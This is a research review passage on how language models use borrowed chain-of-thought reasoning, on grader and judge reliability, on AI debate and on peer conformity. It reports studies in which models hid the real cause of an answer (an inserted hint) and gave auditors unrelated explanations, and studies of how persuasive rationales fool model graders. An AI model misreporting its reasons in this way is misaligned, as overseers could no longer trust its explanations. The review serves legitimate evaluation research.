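Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They altered a single step in the reasoning of nine open-weight models, for example by adding a faulty deduction or a made-up mathematical fact about the problem. In most conditions, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of eight attempts. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that models often reach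 the right answer despite an error in their chain of thought.

The choice of models does not explain the difference, because Li and Goyal's study and von Recum and colleagues' have four models in common. The amount of inserted text is a more likely reason, since one bad step leaves most of a sound argument in place, while a fifth of another solution can redirect the reasoning. In both studies, early disruptions did the most damage.

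Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Recovery also seems to depend on expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. A developer who tidies up a chain of thought before passing it on may therefore remove the phrases that prompt the next model to check it.

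### How training affects recovery

Li and Goyal also trained small models to find out why recovery varies so much. They trained copies of the same base models on correct solutions from one of three models: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three groups reached similar benchmark scores, but the models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often, as did AM-Thinking-32B itself. Since all the training solutions were correct, the weakness must have come from some other feature of AM-Thinking-32B's reasoning, such as its style.

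Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers to problems it attempts itself, removed this disadvantage. It improved recovery by 15 to 29% and benchmark scores by 5 to 8%. Li and Goyal suggest that a model trained by imitation sees only successful solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also rewards it for recovering when its reasoning goes wrong. They did not test this explanation.

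The choice of training data had a less predictable effect. For models trained on a few hundred carefully selected problems, recovery varied widely between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by benchmark score alone could easily pick one that recovers poorly.

### Using good guidance

Li and Goyal's other test measured whether a model can build on good reasoning. They chose questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and began its chain of thought with the first 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. Ten models failed enough mathematics questions to take part. On the questions common to all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%.

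When the researchers chose questions separately for each model, the average rose to 26.7%, but 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the right answer. Some models rejected that answer and gave a wrong one. Coding scores were higher, up to 47.3% on the shared questions. With longer passages, most models did about as well when they had to answer immediately, which shows that much of their success came from solutions already in the guidance.

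The models appear to have lacked the ability to finish the harder problems, even from a good start. An unfamiliar style does not seem to be the obstacle, since they were still at least 98% accurate after another model's opening on questions they could already solve.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from guidance. The researchers gave four weaker models increasingly large portions of the reasoning of three stronger ones. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weaker models scored 16 to 46% alone, but with the complete reasoning they nearly matched the stronger models' scores of 70 to 84%.

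Much of that gain came from copying. When the receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came once the supplied reasoning had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. The 88% overstates how often partial reasoning helped, because it includes questions the receivers could solve alone and gives each receiver several chances to succeed. But Cheng and colleagues found 494 cases in which a receiver failed alone but succeeded with supplied reasoning that had not yet stated the answer. In about half of these, the supplied text contained a useful approach, and in most of the others it contained concrete intermediate results.

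The conflict with Li and Goyal is therefore mostly about which questions to count. Partial reasoning can help a receiver with problems somewhat beyond its unaided ability, but it helps much less with problems the receiver almost never solves on its own.

### Influence that the receiver does not report

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether models acknowledge the effect of inserted reasoning. They wrote 50 requests for lists that would almost certainly include a particular entry, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a hint into the model's chain of thought, written as a decision to leave that entry out. "Extreme" hints gave hatred of humans as the reason, while "plausible" hints gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

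Three reasoning models produced 45,000 lists, 15,000 without a hint and 15,000 with each of two kinds of hint. The researchers then asked why the entry was missing. The table shows, in percent, how often each model named the expected entry and how often it acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Named entry, no hint | Named entry, extreme hint | Named entry, plausible hint | Acknowledged extreme hint | Acknowledged plausible hint |
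|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

In debates, many answer changes are settled before the receiver writes any reasoning, but in this experiment the text inserted into the chain of thought clearly drove the answer. The task made this easy, because a list of great scientists has no single correct version and the hint was a decision to carry out rather than evidence to weigh. The experiment therefore can't show whether a similar hint would override a model's answer to an arithmetic problem.

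Across the three models, over 90% of the explanations did not acknowledge an extreme hint. Many gave an unrelated reason instead, such as that the list favoured scientists whose main work came later in the century. A reply counted as an acknowledgement only if it repeated the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own, so vaguer admissions did not count.

The rates for plausible hints are less certain. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every list with a hint, which suggests that they also asked models that had named the expected entry and so had no omission to explain. Excluding their answers could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate from 35% to as much as 63% for plausible hints, but only from 5% to 7% for extreme hints.

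It is less clear whether the models were concealing anything. In two examples from DeepSeek-R1, the chain of thought after the follow-up question mentions the earlier decision to omit Einstein and includes a plan to give a more acceptable explanation. But the prompt in those examples included a statement that the model's thinking was private, which encourages concealment. Training that discourages hateful statements could also explain why models acknowledged extreme hints less often than plausible ones.

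An auditor who asks a receiver why it gave an answer may get a sensible explanation that is unrelated to the actual cause, whether or not the model intends to mislead. The receiver is most likely to omit the cause when the auditor would object to it. If the system deletes the chain of thought before the auditor asks, the receiver may not have the relevant text to report.

Removing the inserted text and running the question again is a more reliable check, and Hao, Chen and colleagues used it to establish that the hint was responsible. The check requires a record of which model or person wrote each part of the chain of thought. Reading the chain also helps, since the hint appeared there in plain words, but the text alone would not show that someone else had written it.

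Keeping borrowed reasoning in a labelled message may also make its influence easier to trace. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, researchers put a hint against naming Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the developer's instructions or the model's chain of thought. The model explained that the user had asked it to leave Lincoln out when the hint was in the user's message, but gave the user an unrelated historical reason in the other two cases.

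### Reusing stored reasoning

In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a library of an older Gemini model's reasoning on 59,000 problems. For each new question, a search program found the three most relevant entries and added them to the prompt, so the receiver could recognise them as examples and did not have to continue from them.

The researchers compared complete reasoning records with short extracts and with three kinds of rewrites, which kept either the steps, the central idea or the likely mistakes. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the best of the three rewrites in the last column.

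| Questions | Receiver | No examples | Complete reasoning | Short extracts | Best rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-5 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| GPQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.3 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 |

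Complete reasoning lowered accuracy in four of the six rows, while the best rewritten version raised it in all six. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting, because it shows the best of three versions, chosen after the results were known. The AIME set has only 60 questions, so GPT-5's improvement there is about four more correct answers.

The benefit also depends on which model wrote the reasoning. When Arabzadeh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B work through the same 59,000 problems, extracts from its reasoning cut GPT-5's accuracy on GPQA from 83.8% to 52.0%. A strong receiver therefore does not reliably ignore unhelpful examples, even those about other problems.

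### Agreement and accuracy

Reasoning that leads several models to the same answer may or may not capture something true about the problem. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, measured agreement and accuracy separately. They took one model's chain of thought, had another program delete any stated answer, and inserted the rest where five models' own reasoning would go.

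On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%. Accuracy rose far less, from an average of 29% with no reasoning to 40% with the best shared reasoning, which several models had written together. The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. Reasoning from the weakest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 45% to 24%.

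Agreement among receivers that share a chain of thought is weak evidence that their answer is correct. Three equally accurate suppliers that agree provide three times the evidence of one only if they are independent. If three receivers merely follow one supplier's reasoning to its conclusion, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that supplier's own answer.

Cheng and colleagues used agreement among receivers to decide when a supplier could stop reasoning. On AIME, when four receivers had to answer immediately and gave the same answer at two consecutive points, the supplied text already contained the correct answer 92% of the time. Their agreement mostly showed that the supplier had reached a conclusion they could all copy.

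Training can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model on the medical calculations, then gave its reasoning to the same five receivers. Their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy went from 30% to 29%. When a small Llama model was trained the same way, the receivers' agreement also rose, but their accuracy went from 25% to 44%.

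Readers' preferences may not distinguish accurate reasoning from reasoning that models agree on. Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated explanations from four sources, and their ratings followed agreement between models more closely than accuracy. Four sources are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a reason to check borrowed reasoning against known answers, even when it reads well and every receiving model accepts it.

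## Grading an answer that comes with its reasoning

A grader reads the same kind of material as any other receiver, but it judges the supplier's answer instead of giving its own. It can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

The rationale is evidence about whether the answer is right, but it may also be part of what the grader has to assess. Suppose a supplier writes that 4 × 28 is 102, and that 102 plus 15 is 127. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the total is correct. A grader marking the working should take off marks, while one asked only about the total should accept it. The second grader still has reason to check the working if it can't do the sum itself, because bad working usually leads to a wrong answer.

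### Leniency and sensitivity

A grader that accepts more wrong answers after seeing rationales may have lowered its standards, or it may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that every answer strikes the grader as more or less convincing, and that the grader accepts those above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is how much more convincing right answers are than wrong ones on average, in standard deviations. The threshold, written *c*, is zero when the grader is equally likely to make either mistake, and negative when it is lenient. If *H* is the share of right answers the grader accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

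*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

A hypothetical grader accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones when it sees no rationales. Its sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, and its threshold is 0. With rationales, it accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its sensitivity falls to 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53, and its threshold to about −0.5. Most of the rise in accepted wrong answers comes from leniency. If the grader had only lowered its threshold until it accepted 90% of right answers, it would have accepted 34% of wrong ones. The other six percentage points come from the loss of sensitivity.

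Overall accuracy can hide all of this. If half the answers are right, showing the grader rationales lowers its accuracy from 80% to 75%. If nine in ten are right, its accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, because there are few wrong answers to accept. In both cases, the grader's approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4 (80/20) without rationales, but by only 2.25 (90/40) with them.

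### Long chains of thought

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models grade answers to factual and mathematical questions, with and without the supplier's chain of thought. Each set had 500 questions. The graders had to reply immediately, with "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection may mean only that the grader had doubts. Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong graders and the other seven as weak.

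The table covers four of the graders on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The acceptance rates and sensitivities follow from the error rates that Tu and colleagues report. Each cell gives the figure for the answer alone, then the figure for the answer with its reasoning.

| Supplier | Grader | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
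| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 74 → 98 | 23 → 91 | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94 → 97 | 17 → 87 | 2.5 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78 → 98 | 18 → 94 | 1.7 → 0.6 |
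| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 → 78 | 12 → 63 | 2.6 → 0.4 |

Qwen3-8B's fluent reasoning persuaded the weak grader, which accepted 86% of wrong answers. Given the same reasoning, the strong graders accepted fewer wrong answers than before, and their share of correct verdicts rose from 63% to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 76% to 84% for Claude. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong graders can use reasoning as evidence.

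The improvement looks more like strictness than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude also rejected many more right answers, and no strong grader's sensitivity rose. Only 23% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, so a grader that rejects more of everything will score better on them. The small falls in sensitivity could be chance, since there were only 116 right answers.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every grader. GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6%, although only 46.4% of the answers were right. The strong graders lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the change was much more than leniency. Claude accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones than before. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains look plausible and well structured even when they are wrong. They did not measure the quality of the chains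 separately, but GPT-4o's results fit the explanation. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose by 6 or 7 points with reasoning from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which are stronger than Qwen3-8B.

The division into weak and strong graders is only a rough guide. GLM-4-Z1-32B, one of the "weak" models, was the most accurate grader on Natural Questions when graders saw only Qwen3-8B's answers, at 79%. Its accuracy fell to 53% when it also saw the reasoning.

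On a set of competition mathematics problems, 85% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Showing the reasoning behind those answers to a Qwen3-8B grader raised the grader's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%. On a subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, showing the reasoning lowered the grader's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%. A developer who tested the grader only on the full set would have concluded that it should see the reasoning.

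Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The sentences cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18% when placed at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39% when placed at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 24% to 1% with the sentences at the start, although 45% of the answers were right. An irrelevant opening might suggest that the model supplying the reasoning was confused, but it can't justify rejecting nearly every right answer. The graders seem to have marked the reasoning, although they were asked only about the answer.

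### Ordinary explanations and deliberate persuasion

In Tu and colleagues' study, the models that supplied answers differed in both their answers and their reasoning. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept each answer fixed and changed only its explanation. Fourteen models that could read images graded answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misread. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 84 right and 96 wrong, and the explanations. These included a plain justification, the chain of thought that came with the answer, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques.

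| Explanation | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Change in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 57.6 | – |
| Plain justification | 87.4 | 70.3 | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought | 88.3 | 71.4 | −0.45 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 87.4 | 70.1 | −0.39 |

Plain justifications shifted the verdicts as much as deliberate persuasion did. Across the 41 techniques, the increase in wrong answers accepted did not correlate with how rhetorical the argument was. Average sensitivity hardly changed, so the graders had mostly become more lenient. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, even though the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 13 points.

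Explanations made the graders more lenient only when they supported the answer being graded. Generic text made the graders very slightly stricter, and a chain of thought borrowed from another question made them much stricter. The results with generic text also give a rough idea of how often verdicts change for no good reason. Graders accepted 10% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when generic text was added, and 36 to 39% when a plausible explanation was added.

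Two graders did not follow the pattern. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's grading. GPT-5.6 Luna graded more accurately when it saw a plain justification, accepting 83% of right answers instead of 77% and 62% of wrong ones instead of 72%. But on a second set of images, explanations made Luna, too, more likely to accept wrong answers.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected graders from accepting wrong ones. The graders answered 70 easy questions correctly 93% of the time, but they accepted 16% of deliberately wrong answers to those questions without an explanation and 23% with a persuasive one. Cai and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered every question correctly, still accepted 6 percentage points more of the wrong answers when they came with a persuasive explanation.

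### Graders that can check for themselves

Some graders don't have to rely on the supplier's account, because they can run code, query databases and open files. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four such graders the full record of another agent's work and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Each grader judged the work without any hint, then again with a note in its instructions that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident in a verdict. The verdict was always the opposite of the grader's first one, and the note included no reasons for it.

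The next table shows how often the graders changed their verdicts, calculated from the counts for all five sets of tasks.

| Grader | Accuracy without note (%) | Right verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76 | 38 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 11 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 24 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 28 | 42 |

All four graders changed wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, so their own findings must have had some influence. Some deference is also reasonable, since Opus 4.7 was right about three-quarters of the time and a confident human expert might well do better. But a grader that has just confirmed the facts should be much more confident than its average accuracy implies.

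In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database, and a grader had only to check the work. Without the expert's note, the grader found all 200 records and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert over its own check and failed the work with 70% confidence.

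A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classified the overturned verdicts. The panel judged that the grader had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 75% of Opus 4.7's cases and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. The two open-weight graders more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. The Claude models changed right verdicts slightly more often the longer they worked, possibly because difficult cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

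The wording of the note made a large difference. On average across graders and task sets, a confident expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts, while a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned 11%. Some of the 11% may be ordinary inconsistency, which taking the majority of three runs reduces but doesn't remove. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which errors from a list of possible errors it found in an agent's failed work. When told in a note that the errors were present, it marked 46 to 65% of those it had previously left unmarked. When asked to check for them, it marked 22 to 24%. Brown and colleagues found that the graders were usually easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work.

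### Two opposing rationales

A grader that sees only one side's reasons has to find any flaws in them itself. *AI safety via debate* proposes supervising systems more capable than their supervisors by having two models argue for different answers and a judge pick one. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, and that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how well debate works when one side uses rhetorical tricks. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side had been rewritten to be longer, to contain more jargon or logical fallacies, or to make an early impression stick. The rewriting moved judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95%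 confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Six models also judged the debates, but only to screen them. The researchers kept a rewritten debate if it moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect than those tested. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each, so some of this gap may come from two of the stories being easier. No one read a single side's case alone, so the experiment shows that debate doesn't cancel out the effect of rhetoric, but not whether it is safer than hearing one side.

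In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a lone adviser, using both people and models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, either against a copy of itself or alone, answering the judge's questions. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a lone adviser left it at about 50%. However, the people who read debates started lower, so they had more room to improve. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the difference between the final scores could also be due to chance.

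Debate did not reliably help models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, about as much as after hearing a single adviser. Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing.

In a further test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false belief about the general topic before it judged a specific claim. After it heard a lone adviser, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% if the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% if it was false. After a debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. If two opposing arguments seem equally good, they cancel out and leave the grader with its original belief, whether right or wrong. Some other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 4% to 20% after debates when it started with a false belief.

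Earlier studies found a similar trade-off. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a confidently wrong lone adviser sharply reduced GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. It also reports that debate made GPT-4o more robust, though sensitive to speaking order. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who read a model's arguments for both answers moved 1.07 logits towards the answer the model favoured, compared with 1.60 for people who did not read them. The study found no evidence that reading the arguments improved accuracy.

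### What reasoning can expose

Hiding the rationale would prevent most of these errors, but it would also hide problems that don't appear in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined models that had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer text did not, so a grader reading only the answer would have missed the influence. Reading both would not catch every case, because 11.8% of the influenced responses mentioned the hint in neither.

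Reasoning can also show that a right answer was partly luck. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes 24 responses that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Most of the errors were harmless because the model corrected them, made them in a line of thought it abandoned, or reached a conclusion they did not affect. In two cases, the argument for the answer failed. A grader that saw only the answer could not have found any of the 24 errors, even if it had the correct answer for comparison.

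*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three graders on 720 mathematical solutions. Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning, while leaving the final answer right, had no measurable effect on how often they accepted a solution. Changing only the final answer cut acceptance by 75 percentage points for V4-Flash, 64 for Qwen3.6 and 20 for a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When the reasoning contained the same wrong value as the final answer, V4-Flash accepted 25% of the solutions and Qwen3.6 accepted 54%, both more than when only the final answer was wrong. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but these two graders would be more likely to accept an answer of 137 if the working also led to 137.

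One reason may be that graders work out the answer themselves and then stop reading critically. In one example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a grader solves the problem from scratch, confirms the final answer and misses that the student's steps are in the wrong order. In another, the grader notices the reversed steps but finds an excuse to give full marks.

How often model graders catch an error also depends on its type. In repeated tests, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that they identified contradictions in a chain of thought every time, invented details 95.6% of the time, and omissions only 28.4% of the time. Contradictions are visible in the text, but detecting a missing step requires knowledge of what the argument needed.

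Giving the grader a correct reference answer helps it catch wrong answers that look plausible. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), graders gave credit to wrong physics answers because their structure looked right, and a correct reference exposed many of them. But graders can also rely too much on the reference. When the researchers slightly altered some reference solutions to make them wrong, all five graders rejected correct work that didn't match, even though its reasoning was clear and consistent.

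## Resisting wrong answers while accepting corrections

A stricter grader accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. Similarly, if a developer instructs a receiver to stand by its own answers, the receiver will probably keep more of its right answers when a supplier is wrong, but also more of its mistakes when a supplier is right.

### Two scores

*Resistance* is the share of initially correct answers that a receiver keeps when its suppliers are wrong. *Receptivity* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when its suppliers are right. A receiver that never changes its answers would get a perfect score in a study that measures only resistance.

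| Receiver | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always adopts the supplier's answer | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin to decide | 50% | 50% |
| Switches only when the supplier is right | 100% | 100% |

If a receiver is equally likely to switch whether the supplier is right or wrong, its two scores add up to 100%. A higher total shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. The receiver can reach a higher total without understanding the advice if it is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones and gives up the answers it is least sure of.

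### Twenty-three models against a unanimous group

Hussain and Nielbo measured both scores in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone. It then received the question again in a fresh prompt, with scripted answers from other "AI assistants" but without its own first answer. The questions came from MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA (427 hard science questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 factual questions without answer options).

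The table shows the percentage of right answers that the models exchanged for the peers' wrong one.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong, bare answers | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

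The number of wrong peers mattered more than how those peers presented their answers, though the one-line reason gave the models nothing to check. When models abandoned a right answer after seeing four peer answers without explanations, they switched to the peers' answer 84 to 89% of the time. If the longer prompt had simply confused them, their answers would have been more scattered.

On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat adopted the group's wrong answer in 1.8% of cases and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat in 83.7%. More accurate models conformed less (a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA), but size made no clear difference. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. On SimpleQA, a model's accuracy hardly predicted its conformity, since knowing many facts does not help a model check a particular one. Even Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 63% of its right answers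 on that benchmark.

Some of this deference is reasonable. The models answered only about 9% of SimpleQA questions correctly on their own, so they should usually accept an answer that four others agree on, even if this means giving up a few right answers. Lucky guesses also inflate the multiple-choice figures. By Hussain and Nielbo's estimate, guesses account for about 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA, and there is little reason for a model to keep a guess when others disagree. When they counted only right answers that the models had kept after seeing one wrong peer, the models still gave up 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA after seeing four. Those figures may be slightly too low, because this filter also removes answers that were not guesses but that a model gave up easily.

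### Remedies that trade one score for the other

Hussain and Nielbo then tried six changes to the prompt:

- Devil's Advocate has one of the four peers disagree with the others by giving a different wrong answer.
- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and the facts.
- Empowered Persona tells it that it is a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection asks it to reconsider the question carefully on its merits.
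- Anchored Reconsideration tells it to change its answer only for a specific reason.
- Reasoning First asks it to work through the question step by step.

Only Reasoning First let the models write anything before answering. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, compared with the same group of peers without a remedy.

| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
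|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning First | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

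The five immediate-answer remedies and the no-remedy result lie close to a downward-sloping line when resistance is plotted against receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo call it the *resistance–receptivity frontier*. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two sets. A model that must answer at once can only compare the peers' answer with the one it would otherwise give. An instruction can make it favour one or the other, but does not help it identify when the peers are right.

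Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Suppose the receiver is right and its suppliers are wrong in 20 cases, and the reverse in 10. A receiver with 75% resistance and 60% receptivity loses 5 right answers and gains 6. If its resistance and receptivity change by as much as Reflection changed them on MMLU, it loses about 3.4 and gains about 4.5, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. Reflection therefore helps only if the first kind of disagreement is at least about twice as common as the second.

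Reflection might work better if the model could write out its reasoning. Here it had to reconsider the question carefully but reply with only a single letter. Qu and colleagues gave models a separate turn for reflection, but they too allowed only an answer and a confidence score. Harmful revisions fell from 64% to 41% when all the peers were wrong, but helpful revisions also fell, from 53% to 33%, when all the peers were right.

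Changing a model's internal state can produce the same trade-off. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how models respond when a user replies to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and offers no alternative. When Lee added a particular pattern to the internal state of Qwen3-4B, the model stopped abandoning right answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

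Lee then applied the pattern only where the model's first answer seemed likely to be right. This improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 when Lee used the answer key to decide where to apply it. Hao and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-4o. Encouraging independence in the receivers most likely to adopt a peer's answer reduced both harmful and helpful switches, and accuracy did not detectably change. When they used the answer key to find receivers that had started out right, encouraging independence raised accuracy by 14.6 points among those most at risk of switching. Both methods failed without the answer key because they lacked information about which answers were right.

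### Are models easier to mislead or to correct?

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead. They gave four small models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering, each model saw its own answer alongside those of six simulated people, who gave no reasons (for example, "I go with (B)"). In the comparison condition, three of these people gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

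When all six people were wrong, the harmful revision rate rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were right, the helpful revision rate rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. These increases, 47 and 19 points, exaggerate how much more a wrong group sways models than a right one, because the comparison condition already favoured the right answer by three votes to one over any alternative, which probably kept harmful revisions low and helpful ones high. The rates under unanimous groups, 63% and 52%, are much closer. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the group almost every time, whether it was right or wrong.

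*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models lose more right answers than they gain. But the models in its simulated quiz had more opportunities to be misled than corrected, because each peer had a two-in-three chance of contradicting a model that was right and only a one-in-three chance of giving the right answer to a model that was wrong.

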